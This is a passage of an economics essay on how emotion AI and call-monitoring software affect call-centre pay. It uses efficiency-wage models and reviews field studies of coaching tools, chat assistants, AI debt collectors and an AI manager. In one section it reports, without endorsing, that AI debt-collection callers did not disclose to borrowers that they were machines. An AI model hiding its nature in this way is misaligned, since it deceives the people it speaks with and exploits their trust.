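| q | Rate at which the firm catches and dismisses an agent who coasts | 0.5, then 1 |

An agent who always coasts goes unnoticed for two years on average when q is 0.5 and for one year when q is 1.

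Having the job is worth J more to an agent than being unemployed. An agent who coasts saves effort worth e a year but runs a yearly risk q of losing J. To deter coasting, qJ must be at least e, so J must be at least e/q.

The value of the job also depends on pay. An agent who makes the effort is better off than an unemployed person by w − e − z a year. That advantage ends at rate b, and the agent discounts the future at rate r, so J = (w − e − z)/(r + b). Setting this equal to e/q gives the lowest wage at which agents will work properly:

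w = z + e + (r + b)e/q

Pay has to match what the agent would have without the job, make up for the effort, and include a rent of (r + b)e/q so that the agent loses something if dismissed. Only the rent depends on monitoring.

If supervisors listen to a few calls and q is 0.5, pay is 20 + 10 + 4 = 34, and the job is worth 20 more than unemployment. If the firm buys software that scores every call and q rises to 1, pay is 20 + 10 + 2 = 32, and the job is worth only 10 more. The agent does the same work for $2,000 a year less, and the job's advantage over unemployment falls by half.

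The formula also suggests that firms with high turnover have the most to gain. They must pay more rent because people who expect to leave soon have less to lose from dismissal. If b were 0.4 instead of 0.15, doubling q would cut pay from $39,000 to $34,500, a saving of $4,500 per agent. Call centres, where many people quit, are therefore a natural market for this software, even if it doesn't improve the calls.

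### How output can rise while pay falls

In the example so far, output has not changed, because agents were already making the effort. The only change is that the firm pays less for it. But the firm could also use the software to ask for more effort.

Suppose the employer now requires more friendliness, which raises agents' effort from 10 to 11. With q at 1, pay must be 20 + 11 + 2.2 = 33.2. If output rises in line with effort, each agent produces 10% more than before the software and earns $800 less. The job is worth 11 more than unemployment, down from 20. Agents lose far more than $800 because the work is also harder. A study that measured only pay would find only a small loss, and one that measured only productivity would find a clear success.

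The employer could instead keep pay at 34 and raise the required effort to about 11.7. Pay would look unaffected, but the agent would be worse off by almost as much.

This reasoning assumes that agents make the effort only because they fear being fired. Many are polite because they like people or take pride in the job. Monitoring these agents more closely gains the employer little, though the employer may still feel entitled to cut their pay.

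### If every employer buys the software

The calculation holds z at 20, as though the agent's prospects outside the firm stay the same. That is reasonable if only one call centre buys the software, but if they all do, the agent's next job will be worse too.

In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, the value of being unemployed, z, is the benefit a person receives plus the rate at which they find work multiplied by what a job is worth. For illustration, suppose benefits and free time are worth 10 and people find jobs at a rate of 0.5 a year, or after two years on average. If jobs are worth 20, z is 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If all employers adopt the software and jobs are worth only 10, z falls to 15 and pay falls to 27, below the 32 that a firm would pay if it alone adopted the software.

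But cheaper labour also encourages firms to hire, so better monitoring reduces both wages and unemployment in the model. If people began finding jobs twice as fast, z would return to 20 and pay to 32. Unemployed people get work sooner, but the work is worth less to them, so whether they are better off overall depends on how much hiring increases. People who already had jobs lose unless hiring increases very strongly.

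A company that cuts pay after buying emotion AI software may lose workers to competitors that have not bought it, which limits how far it can cut. This limit weakens as the software spreads, so an early study of a single firm could understate later pay cuts.

### When the software accuses the wrong people

Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that the firm never dismisses someone who is working properly. This assumption is too favorable to emotion AI, which often misreads people. We can extend the model by letting f be the rate at which the firm wrongly dismisses agents who make the effort.

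An agent who works now loses the job at rate b + f, so the job is worth (w − e − z)/(r + b + f) to them. An agent who coasts saves the effort and loses the job at rate b + q, so it is worth (w − z)/(r + b + q). The wage has to be high enough to make these equal:

w = z + e(r + b + q)/(q − f)

The job is then worth e/(q − f) more than unemployment. When f is zero, both formulas are the same as before.

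The difference between q and f is now what matters, because agents have a reason to be friendly only if it protects them. The table compares some combinations.

| Who does the monitoring | q | f | Pay | Value of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors who make no mistakes | 0.5 | 0 | 34 | 20 |
| Software that makes no mistakes | 1 | 0 | 32 | 10 |
| Software that makes many | 1 | 0.2 | 35 | 12.5 |
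| Supervisors who make some | 0.5 | 0.1 | 37.5 | 25 |
| Software that makes equally many | 1 | 0.1 | 33.3 | 11.1 |

An f of 0.2 is high, since it means wrongly dismissing about 20 agents a year in a centre of 100. The firm pays $1,000 more than it did with faultless supervisors, and it also has to buy the software and replace the people it dismisses. The agents get the $1,000, but their jobs last under three years on average instead of nearly seven, so the job is worth less to them even though it pays more. Both sides would have been better off without the software, and with these numbers the same is true for any f between about 0.14 and 0.5.

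Defenders of people analytics point out that supervisors also misjudge people. If the software wrongly dismisses as many agents as supervisors do, 10 in 100 a year, it lowers pay from 37.5 to 33.3, and the employer gains again.

Fairer monitoring can reduce pay too. If the supervisors stopped making mistakes, the firm could cut pay from 37.5 to 34 without agents slacking off, and the job's value would fall from 25 to 20. Agents would gain only until the firm adjusted the wage. I don't expect many employers to calculate this, but they might notice that they can pay less and still keep discipline.

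The software's errors also rarely affect all workers equally. Suppose the firm pays everyone 32, the right wage if the software is accurate, but the software misreads agents with a certain accent and the firm wrongly dismisses them at a rate of 0.2. Because their friendliness does not register, the job is worth 5 to them with effort and 10 without it, so they are better off not trying. The firm would then see that these agents really are less friendly and conclude that the software was right about them.

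### Spending money to pay workers less

In the earlier example, the accurate software saves the employer $2,000 per agent. If it costs $1,500 per agent, the firm buys it and gains $500. The agent loses $2,000 and serves no more callers than before. The firm and agent together are $1,500 worse off, because the software only transfers $2,000 from the agent to the firm.

*The labor market and corporate structure* (Acemoglu and Newman, 2002) shows that firms generally tend to monitor workers more than would maximise net output. In the simplest version of its model, a worker caught shirking gets no pay. Workers therefore make the effort if pay is at least e/q, where e is the cost of effort to the worker and q is the chance that the firm catches a shirker. The firm can raise q, and so lower pay, by spending more on monitoring. It counts the lower pay as a saving, but for society as a whole pay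 is only a transfer, and the real costs are effort and monitoring. The firm therefore always spends too much on monitoring. Economists call this rent-seeking, which means using resources to get a larger share of what already exists.

In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, a tax on profits that paid for higher wages would increase net output, because better-paid workers need less monitoring. But the tax would leave owners worse off. Shapiro and Stiglitz also find that firms can monitor too much, and they suggest taxing monitoring.

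Acemoglu and Newman compare their theory with data on the number of managers per worker in six countries from 1973 to 1995. The US and Canada had more managers per worker than Japan, Italy, Spain and Norway, and their ratio rose much faster. Pay for less-skilled American workers fell over roughly the same period, which fits the idea that employers replace wages with supervision. This is weak evidence, though, because countries define "manager" differently and many other things changed in those years. The theory would also predict that a minimum wage or a union wage reduces monitoring, since a firm that has to pay well anyway gains less from watching its workers.

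Many economists attribute rising inequality to computers making skilled workers more productive. In *A model of power-biased technological change* (2007), Peter Skott and Frederick Guy argue that new technology also let firms monitor low-skill workers more closely, which reduced those workers' power. In their model, this can lower low-skill workers' relative pay while making them work harder, and can also raise their unemployment. The unemployment result is the opposite of Shapiro and Stiglitz's, and is possible because effort can vary, so a firm that gets more work out of each person may need fewer people. The increase in effort helps tell the two explanations apart, because the skills explanation gives no reason for low-paid work to become more intense.

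Their argument implies that call-centre agents and managers might fare very differently under the same software. The software can easily score an agent's tone on every call but not a manager's judgement about how to staff the centre, so agents may lose their rents while managers keep theirs.

### Bonuses for work the firm could not see before

The most optimistic argument for workers is that measurement lets a firm reward good work. Suppose an agent would need at least $3,000 a year to justify the extra effort of calming more angry callers, and keeping those customers is worth $5,000 to the firm. If the firm can't tell whether the agent made the effort, it won't pay for it and the agent won't make it. With a reliable score, the firm could pay a $4,000 bonus for the effort, leaving each side $1,000 better off.

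In this example the software creates something for the firm and the agent to share, whereas in the earlier examples it only reduced the cost of work people were already doing. Both would accept any bonus between $3,000 and $5,000. A bonus of $3,100 raises the agent's recorded pay by that amount, but the agent gains only $100 after subtracting the $3,000 cost of the effort, while the firm gains $1,900. A rise in pay is therefore not enough to show that workers have gained.

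The worker also has to trust the firm to pay. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) show why employment promises that courts cannot enforce hold only if both sides want to keep them. Shapiro and Stiglitz raise the same problem when they ask why workers don't hand over a deposit that they lose if the firm catches them shirking. Workers may not have the money and, more fundamentally, the firm could falsely accuse them and keep the deposit.

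An emotion score could make this better or worse. A firm that controls the software can change the pass mark or blame the model for a missing bonus, and the agent cannot check. But a written rule applied to recorded scores is easier to dispute than a supervisor's impression. The bonus argument is much stronger if agents can see their scores and have someone outside the firm review them.

### Workers with somewhere else to go

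Economists since Adam Smith have argued that unpleasant jobs must pay more, other things being equal, or nobody would choose them. The extra pay is called a compensating wage differential. If two call centres are identical except that one scores its agents' emotions, that one should have to pay more.

The wage formula can include the stress and lost privacy of being monitored. Suppose they are as bad for an agent as losing d a year in pay. They are the same whether the agent works or coasts, so the wage becomes z + d + e + (r + b)e/q, which is higher by the full amount of d. If the software is accurate and d is 3, the firm has to pay 35, up from 34 before, and would be better off without the software. Even a firm with a queue of applicants must pay the extra, because people who dislike their job are less afraid of losing it.

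This result may be too optimistic about workers' gains. If every employer uses the software, the next job is just as unpleasant, so z falls and the firm no longer needs to make up for d in full. Agents also can't ask to be compensated for monitoring they don't know about, and some won't know. Secret monitoring doesn't deter anyone, but the employer can still use the scores to decide whom to dismiss. Finally, if enough agents don't mind the software, a call centre can fill its jobs with them and pay no premium. Those who do mind have to leave or put up with it.

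Scarce workers have another advantage in Acemoglu and Newman's model, which is that firms monitor them less. With e at 10, a firm that catches 40% of shirkers has to pay 25 to make agents work properly, and a firm that catches 50% can pay 20. Now suppose that competitors are offering agents 25 for the same work. The firm must match that to hire anyone, and at 25 agents will work properly with only 40% detection because they don't want to lose the wage. Paying for better detection would gain the firm nothing.

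A tight labour market also makes workers less afraid of dismissal, which gives firms a reason to monitor more. Acemoglu and Newman find that other forces outweigh this one, but only if the firm can withhold some pay, such as a bonus, from people it dismisses, or if monitoring becomes more expensive as wages rise because supervisors want higher wages too. Software weakens the second condition, because a subscription to a call-scoring service does not get more expensive when supervisors are hard to find. If emotion AI replaces supervisors, workers might therefore benefit less from a labour shortage than they used to.

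### Skills that other employers value

Some tools might teach workers lasting skills. A call center agent who learns from good feedback how to calm an angry caller can take that skill to another employer, so the current one has to pay more to keep them.

In the formula, this raises z. An agent's future is worth z/r plus the value of the job, which before the software is 20/0.05 + 20 = 420. With the software, the job is worth 10, so z must rise from 20 to 20.5 to leave the agent as well off, since 20.5/0.05 + 10 = 420. Pay would then be 32.5, still lower than before. Coaching that raised an agent's prospects by a little over $500 a year would therefore more than make up for the loss of rent, so lower pay is not proof of a worse deal either.

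The calculation favors the software by assuming that the benefit lasts forever. People retire and skills go out of date, so the coaching has to be worth more each year than the calculation implies. The skill also has to be visible and useful to other employers. Knowing how to speak so that one vendor's model detects warmth is worth very little at a firm that uses a different model, or none. A bad record that followed the agent to the next firm would push z in the opposite direction.

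The tool's design matters more here than its accuracy as a monitor. Feedback that only the agent sees can raise z without raising q, so the employer gets a better worker but no extra power to cut the rent. But the employer pays for the tool, and has less reason to buy it if it expects trained agents to leave.

### Putting on an act for the software

In the models so far, workers choose whether to make an effort but never try to fool the software. People can fake emotions, though, and anyone who knows that software is monitoring them has a reason to. *When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users* (Yu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies this using game theory, the mathematics of people who respond to one another's choices. Its main case is customer service, where the software assesses the customer's emotions and the firm uses the result to decide how much help or compensation to offer.

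Yu (2023), in *Algorithms and User Behaviors*, a doctoral dissertation, gives an earlier version of the model. The players are a firm and its customers, and they move in this order:

1. The firm decides whether to use the software and commits to a rule. Compensation is a fixed amount plus β times the anger that the software detects.
2. Each customer, who knows how upset they really are, decides how much anger to show. Exaggerating takes effort, and some people are better at it than others.
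3. The software measures the anger with some random error, or noise, and the firm pays according to the rule.

The firm wants compensation to match how upset the customer really is, because too much wastes money and too little may lose the customer. It can also lose when anger spreads, for example in public reviews. The customer wants more compensation, and exaggerates until the extra compensation is no longer worth showing more anger. The anger they show is η + sβγ/2, where η is how upset they are, s is how much they care about compensation, β is how much the firm relies on the software, and γ is how easily they exaggerate. Customers therefore exaggerate more when the firm relies more on the software, which makes its readings less trustworthy.

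In a simple example, exaggeration hurts customers but not the firm. Suppose all customers are equally good at exaggerating, with s and γ both equal to 2, calls are private, and the variance of how upset customers really are is 1. If the software is exact, the firm's best choice is a β of 1. Everyone then exaggerates by 2 points, and the effort lowers each customer's payoff by 2. The firm can work out the exaggeration and subtract it from the fixed payment, so it matches compensation to feelings perfectly and loses nothing. Customers have to exaggerate to avoid getting less than the others, but on average they get no more compensation than if nobody had exaggerated.

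Suppose the software's errors also have a variance of 1. The firm trusts it less and cuts β to 0.5. Customers then exaggerate by only 1 point and lose 0.5 each, while the firm loses 0.5 because its compensation is inaccurate. The total loss falls from 2 to 1. The worse software leaves customers and society as a whole better off, but the firm worse off.

In this version, noise always hurts the firm, which makes sense because a firm with exact software could also choose a β of 0.5. When the firm uses the software at all, it relies on it more than is best for society, and Yu argues for limits on the use of emotional data rather than a ban. If calls are private, the firm gains from using the software at least a little, however noisy it is, because a small β costs almost nothing and still gives the firm some information.

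The model also compares the software with human agents. Employees who deal with angry customers may give away too much out of sympathy, or too little because they feel abused, and the work wears them down. Software becomes more attractive as these costs rise. Texas McCombs' *How Can (A)I Help You?*, a summary from Yu's university, reports that Yu recommends using software for the first contact with irate customers, with people stepping in when a case needs more nuance. That could spare call-centre agents some of the worst calls. But the model includes their distress only as a cost to the firm, so the firm could also solve the problem by replacing the agents if that saved money.

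### Why errors might help an employer that monitors its staff

Yu, Xue and colleagues also apply their model to employees. The firm can monitor them with emotion AI or hire a human manager, and the employees respond strategically in either case. Noise in the software may increase the profit from monitoring employees, whereas it hurts the firm in the customer version, as wrongful dismissals do in the call-centre example.

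One reason this can happen is that a firm gains nothing when a customer exaggerates, but it does gain when an agent puts on extra friendliness, because callers hear it and friendliness is what the firm pays agents for. An employer may therefore benefit from uncertainty that makes agents exaggerate their friendliness.

Suppose an agent gets a $200 monthly bonus for a friendliness score of at least 70. The agent's natural score is 60, and each extra point takes effort the agent values at $10. If the software is exact, the agent aims for 70 and gains $100 after subtracting the effort. If the score can instead be off by up to 5 points either way, with all errors in that range equally likely, an agent who aims for 70 misses the bonus half the time. Each extra point then raises the chance of getting the bonus by 10 percentage points, which is worth $20. So the agent aims for 75, which guarantees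 the bonus. The employer gets friendlier calls for the same $200, and the agent's gain falls to $50.

If the errors can reach 15 points either way, an extra point adds only about $7 to the expected bonus but still costs the agent $10. The agent stops trying and collects the bonus one month in six by luck. Small errors can help this employer, but large ones make the bonus scheme fail.

With exact software, the employer could also have got 75 by raising the pass mark to 75. Noise is useful only if something stops the employer from doing that, such as a target in the contract or fear of a dispute with staff. That may be fairly common, since leaving a vague score alone is easier than announcing a tougher standard.

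In the wage example, agents either make the effort or don't, so they can't try a little harder to be safe. Errors sometimes lead the firm to dismiss a friendly agent, which makes friendliness less worthwhile, so the employer has to raise pay to restore the incentive. Whether noise helps the employer therefore depends on whether workers can respond by trying harder. Workers gain little in either case. The agent with the bonus works harder for the same money, and the agent who fears dismissal is paid more but could be dismissed by mistake at any time.

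## What gains have been measured, and did pay rise with them?

Several field studies have found that software can make customer service faster or more pleasant. None shows that workers' pay rose as a result, and most of the researchers had no pay records to examine. Employers' gains are therefore much better documented than workers' gains.

### Software that helps agents calm customers

The field study closest to the call-centre case took place at two Dutch pension funds. For *Half human, half machine* (2020), Henkel, Bromuri and colleagues built software that analysed the customer's voice, not the agent's. Every three seconds it updated an emoticon on the agent's screen to show whether the customer sounded angry, afraid, sad, disgusted, surprised, happy or neutral. It gave no advice about what to do next. Thirty people with years of call-centre experience labelled about 28,000 short stretches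 of real calls to train it. On calls held back for testing, its labels were right about 67% of the time, compared with 56% to 64% for ordinary listeners who hear speech without context.

The call-centre manager randomly assigned 20 agents to workstations with the software and 20 to workstations without it. Over four weeks they took 2,459 calls. After each call the agent recorded the customer's main emotion at the start and at the end, how hard they had tried to change it, how stressful the call was, and how they had felt.

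The software seemed to help most when calls began badly. When customers started out angry, afraid, sad or disgusted, 8.4% of calls (about 33 of 395) ended with the customer in a negative mood if the agent had the software, compared with 18.1% (about 56 of 309) if the agent did not.

Agents rated their own mood about the same with the software (5.98 out of 7) as without it (6.00). Their stress was slightly higher with the software, at 1.58 against 1.42 on the same scale. Henkel and colleagues think two effects cancelled out, with agents feeling better when they succeeded with a customer and worse from the strain of a new tool. They expect the strain to fade with practice, but four weeks was too short to find out. They also tell managers that such tools can protect staff from the emotional toll of service work, a stronger claim than the unchanged averages support.

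The software's largest effect on agents was to increase their effort. They rated how hard they tried to change the customer's emotions at 4.87 with the software and 3.19 without. So the pension funds got calmer customers partly because agents worked harder at calming them. The researchers did not measure pay, and nothing in the study suggests that agents were paid more for the extra effort.

Even the effect on customers is uncertain, because agents supplied every rating and could see the software's assessment while they formed their own. Agents with the software recorded a negative emotion at the start of 31.5% of their calls, against 25.6% for agents without it. The difference may be chance, but the software's emoticon may also have led agents to record a slightly worried caller as "afraid". Such callers are easy to reassure, so the software would look effective even if it had not changed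 any calls. Henkel and colleagues accept that the display may have influenced the ratings, and suggest having outsiders label recordings of the calls. Agents could also opt out of the study, so those who took part may have been keener on technology than most.

Only 5.7% of the pension-fund calls began with anger, so the effect on a complaints line might be bigger or more stressful. The study also doesn't show how agents react when software scores their own voices for a supervisor, which is the more common worry about emotion AI at work.

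### Cogito's figures for Humana

Vendors report bigger gains. Cogito sells software that analyses both voices on a call and sends the agent prompts such as "speaking quickly" or "frequent overlaps". According to Best Practice AI's *Humana achieves 28-percent increase in customer satisfaction*, a summary for business readers, the US health insurer Humana used it to raise customer satisfaction by 28% and employee engagement during calls by 63%.

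The summary attributes both numbers to Cogito, but the results section says that Cogito's clients experience "up to" these increases. "Up to" describes the best result any client has had, and that client may not be Humana. The page also doesn't define "employee engagement during calls," which could mean that agents liked their jobs more or only that the software rated their voices as livelier.

Cogito's more detailed accounts of Humana include neither figure. One is a business award entry submitted by a public relations firm, Stevie Awards' *Cogito Corporation* (2020). Another is a web page, Cogito's *Lower Talk Time and Increase First Call Resolution*. Cogito has also published a brochure that names no client, *Augmenting phone professionals to drive transformative outcomes* (2020), and a case study of an unnamed regional health plan, Cogito (2021). The table lists the main claims from these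 sources and from managers at MetLife.

| Where the claim appears | Client | Customer satisfaction or recommendation | Problems solved on first contact | Length of call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevie Awards entry | Humana | +14 points | +6.3% | −17% |
| Cogito web page | Humana | No figure | +6.3% | −7% |
| Cogito brochure | Not named | +14% | +16% | −10% |
| Cogito case study | Regional health plan | +23% | +3% | −15% |
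| Best Practice AI | MetLife | +13% | +3.5% | No figure |

The award entry reports that Humana's calls were 17% shorter, while the web page reports 7%. Neither explains the difference, but the figures might cover different periods or groups of agents.

None of these figures can show that the software caused the improvement. Most are just a rise or fall, with no comparison group. Firms that buy coaching software are usually also trying to improve their service in other ways, so some improvement would probably have happened without it. Vendors also choose which clients to write about, and they are unlikely to pick one whose results got worse.

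The health plan's case study compares 500 agents who used Cogito with others who did not, but it doesn't explain how the company chose them. If the plan had given the software first to quicker agents, who already averaged 8.5 minutes a call while the others averaged 10, the users' calls would have been 15% shorter before anyone switched the software on. One of the charts also measures success by Cogito's own customer-experience score. The same software coaches the agents, so the score could rise because they had learned what the software scores highly.

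Cogito says that a Fortune 100 health insurer cut the number of members who left by 27%, with projected savings of $53 million a year. MIT News reports that another insurer enrolled 4% more customers after a trial covering 300,000 members, and puts the gain at a few million dollars in profit. Neither dollar figure subtracts the price of the software, so neither is a return on investment.

Joshua Feast, Cogito's co-founder, calls the product a "win-win" because employees become more productive and feel more valuable. In that account, the company gains money but employees gain only a feeling. Cogito's best evidence on workers is that agent turnover at the regional health plan fell by 10%, or about three percentage points, judging by a chart whose scale runs from 29% to 35%. People do tend to stay in jobs they like, but Cogito doesn't explain how the agents were chosen, which affects this figure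 as much as the others.

According to the same case study, supervisors used to review 3% of calls and now have data on all of them. In the wage models of the previous section, this change lets an employer pay less, but the case study doesn't cover pay. Verint, which now owns Cogito, sells a tool that scores both the employee's and the customer's experience on every call.

### Assistants that suggest what to say

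Much better evidence comes from a tool that does similar work in the same kind of workplace, though it is not emotion AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies 5,172 support agents at a large US company that sells business software. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by text chat. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, read each chat and suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. Its developers gave extra weight to chats by the best agents and trained it to prefer replies that expressed empathy.

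The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, and members of the same team got it at different times. The researchers could therefore compare changes in each agent's results with changes over the same months among agents who did not have it. This comparison removed the effect of anything else that sped everyone up, such as the end of tax season. Managers chose who went first and could have favoured strong agents, but the gains were at least as large when the researchers used each team's start date instead of each person's, and they were similar in a small randomised pilot.

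Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour, about 2.3 instead of 2. Less skilled and newer agents improved by 30%. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little.

The agents' working day also seems to have improved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, using sentiment analysis, that the tone of customers' messages improved by half a standard deviation, a large change. Customers also asked to speak to a manager almost 25% less often. Agents put up with swearing and abuse, so they benefit when customers are more polite. Customer satisfaction in surveys did not change, however.

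The assistant was also associated with a drop of around 10 percentage points in quitting among agents with less than six months in the job, about 25% of whom normally left. The researchers trust this result less than the others, because each person quits only once and managers may have given the assistant to people they expected to stay. If it is right, it saves the employer a lot of money, since industry estimates put the cost of replacing a US agent at $10,000 to $20,000.

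Some agents may have gained skills they could take to other jobs. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely. Agents' written English also became more fluent, especially in the Philippines. The study did not follow agents to their next jobs, so it can't show whether other employers paid more for these skills.

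The researchers had no data on individual pay. Managers told them that agents receive an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour, and that bonuses make up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay. The managers believed some agents may have earned bigger bonuses with the assistant.

Even if bonuses had risen by the full 15%, agents would have received the smaller part of the gain. Their total pay would have risen by 3% to 6%, while the company's labour cost for each problem solved would have fallen by about 8% to 10%, not counting the cost of the software.

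Bonus gains may not last, either. Managers said companies commonly raise targets when too many agents meet them, a practice economists call a ratchet. Suppose the target is 2.2 problems an hour, and an experienced agent earns the bonus by solving 2.4 with or without the assistant. If newer colleagues improve and the company raises the target to 2.5, the experienced agent loses the bonus despite solving as many problems as before. The assistant may have learned some of its suggestions from that agent's chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may need to pay people for helping to train such systems.

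The effect on jobs is also uncertain. The researchers estimate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. But better service might bring in more customers with questions, and the company would then need more agents. The data cover only one firm over a fairly short time, so they aren't enough to tell which happened.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, which shows that good agents can lose more than a little quality. Some chat agents, who mostly handled refunds, returns and late deliveries, got an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. They worked faster and got better ratings from customers, but their customers were no less likely to return with the same problem within three days.

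Agents with the lowest ratings beforehand improved the most. Ratings fell among the top fifth, and more of their customers returned with the same problem. These agents handle several chats at once, and with the assistant they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues think the assistant interrupted a way of working that already suited these agents.

The experiment's main outcomes are speed, ratings and repeat contacts, not pay. Where an employer ties bonuses to ratings, a tool like this would shift bonus money from the best agents to weaker ones, even if the total stayed the same. An emotion AI tool that coached everyone towards one standard of friendliness could similarly shift money away from agents whose own style already worked.

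### When software makes the calls

Employers can also use software instead of employees to do emotional labour. Debt collection is a good test of this, because collectors have to sound sympathetic with some borrowers and stern with others, and the company can measure how much money is collected.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, Fang, Chang and colleagues ran two randomised field experiments with a loan-collection firm. They compared human collectors with AI callers that did not tell borrowers they were AI. Both were told which emotion to show, and the AI callers displayed it more accurately. When the instructions suited the borrower (positive with people slightly behind, negative with those who were repeatedly late), AI collected 49% to 94% more than people did. When the instructions were unsuitable, AI did worse, because it followed them anyway while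 human collectors presumably used some judgement.

*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* advises firms to use AI to reduce burnout among frontline staff. AI could do that for collectors who keep their jobs and move to less draining work, but those who lose their jobs would escape the angry calls only by losing their wages. The results cover repayments and the display of emotion, with no figures on what happened to the collectors. The firm's extra money came from borrowers, and AI's advantage was greater when the suitable emotion was negative.

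*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the opposite result. In experiments at a Chinese consumer finance company, AI callers were much less effective than people. The company randomly assigned some late borrowers to AI callers for the first few days and others to human callers throughout. By the fifth day, the AI group had repaid less, and the gap equaled 12% of the amount overdue. Human callers then took over the AI group and closed most of the gap, but a difference of 0.7 percentage points remained a year later.

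The callers may explain part of the disagreement. An earlier version of the paper, *Better than Human* (2024), describes a synthetic voice that borrowers could easily recognise as a machine, and a script that sorted their answers into five categories. Borrowers made fewer promises to pay and broke more of those they made. The cases date from 2021 and 2022, and today's voice systems can converse far more naturally. But if people feel less bound by a promise to a machine, better speech will help only while borrowers don't know they are talking to one. Choi and colleagues cite a sales experiment in which AI callers matched skilled human callers, but their success rate fell by 80% when they disclosed that they were AI.

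In the Chinese data, partial replacement also affected the workers who remained. After the company improved its AI callers, the AI callers collected more in the first five days and left harder cases for the human callers who took over on the sixth. The human callers then collected 3 percentage points less. Part of their salary depends on performance, so better software could reduce their pay even if they worked just as well, unless the company lowered their targets.

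Harder cases may also lead workers to quit. Callers who by chance received 2 percentage points more borrowers with low credit scores were 3.7 percentage points more likely to quit within three months. This casts doubt on the common promise that AI will take the routine calls and leave people the interesting ones, because in debt collection the calls left for people are with the borrowers least able or willing to pay.

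Choi and colleagues had salary data, which they used to test whether AI saved the company money. Even after counting salaries, they found AI less cost-effective than people except on the smallest debts. Their calculation leaves out the cost of recruiting and training people, which would favour AI if included, and the cost of developing the software, which would favour people.

Their paper also documents a case in which software that analyses calls directly affects workers' pay. Callers can keep a case for another day if they record that the borrower promised to pay, which gives them a reason to record promises that nobody made. The company uses AI to check the conversations and deducts money from the salaries of callers who recorded a false promise. Honest colleagues benefit from the check, but a caller loses money if the software misreads a vague answer.

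### An AI manager that paid 40% less

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people object or work less when software lowers their pay. The 382 participants played Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. Each worker had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated them as a beginner, intermediate or advanced player, which earned them nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. The workers then said how fair the rating was, and they reported their motivation in every round.

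The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of four kinds of manager.

| Manager | Average pay per round | Difference from human manager | Effect on motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled human player | 29 cents | – | – |
| Human player with AI advice | 26 cents | No clear difference | No clear change |
| AI using rules that people had set | 18 cents | About −40% | No clear change |
| AI trained on ratings of game videos | 11 cents | About −60% | Fell |

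Workers with a human manager thought a rating was unfair if it was lower than the one they would have given themselves. Workers managed by the rule-based AI reacted much less to such a gap. Dong and colleagues call this result "silent exploitation" and think people take a low rating from a machine less personally because they do not see it as disrespectful.

"Cut wages by 40%" can mislead, because nobody's pay fell during the experiment. Workers under the AI earned less than workers under human managers and had no way of knowing it. In a real firm, people compare payslips with colleagues and remember last year's pay.

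The sums were also small. Everyone received $7.80 for taking part, whatever their ratings. Bonuses over the three rounds averaged about 87 cents from a human manager and 54 cents from the rule-based AI, a gap of nearly 40% in bonuses but only about 4% in total earnings. A call-centre agent who lost 40% of their wages might be unable to pay the rent, and would probably react differently.

The human managers may also have been unusually generous. They were other players paid a fixed 50 cents a round, so giving high ratings did not reduce their pay. They rated 46% of performances as advanced, although only 31% of workers described themselves that way. A supervisor with a bonus budget would probably be stricter, which would narrow the gap between human and AI managers.

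The experiment also doesn't prove that motivation held up under the rule-based AI. Workers reported their own enjoyment, effort, pressure and choice, and the estimated change in motivation was −0.07, with a plausible range from −0.20 to 0.05. That range includes the 0.14 drop the researchers detected with the stricter AI, so the rule-based AI may have lowered motivation too, by an amount the experiment was too small to detect.

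Emotion AI judges feelings, whereas the rule-based AI in this experiment judged how quickly a player advanced towards the pickaxe, which the player could see. An agent whom the software labels irritable knows better than anyone whether that is true, and a wrong label for one's feelings may hurt more than a low score in a game. Accuracy could therefore affect how much workers tolerate, and emotion AI is often inaccurate. The experiment also prevented workers from talking to each other, so they could not organise a complaint.

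Workers' reactions to AI feedback are not always muted. *The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a field experiment on performance feedback, found that telling employees their feedback came from AI had a negative effect, though a weaker one among those who had been with the company longer. Because it studied real employees, it is probably a better guide than Dong's experiment to how agents would respond to a sentiment score. Dong's experiment is more useful as a warning that the complaints that normally restrain a stingy manager may be weaker when software does the rating.

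### Whether emotional labour earns more

These studies all cover particular tools, mostly over weeks or months. Another approach is to ask whether employers generally pay more for jobs that demand emotional labour. If they do, a tool that makes agents friendlier might eventually raise the agents' pay.

Theresa Glomb, John Kammeyer-Mueller and Maria Rotundo compared wages across occupations in a 2004 paper, *Emotional Labor Demands and Compensating Wage Differentials*. They found that more emotional labour went with higher wages in jobs with high cognitive demands, but with lower wages in jobs with low cognitive demands. A doctor or lawyer seems to earn a premium for managing difficult feelings, while a shop assistant does not.

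Later work on social skills fits this pattern. David Deming reported in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) that US employment and wages had grown especially strongly since 1980 in jobs that require both mathematical and social skills. Neither result proves that emotional demands cause the difference in pay. Jobs that demand constant friendliness and little else may pay badly because many people can do them, or because their workers have few alternatives.

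The finding about less cognitively demanding jobs fits the previous section's point that workers may get little extra pay for unpleasant work if their other options are just as bad. It also suggests that emotion AI could affect pay differently within one industry. Employers pay for agents who can both solve complicated technical problems and calm people down. Agents who read from a script have less bargaining power, and their calls are the easiest for software to take over.

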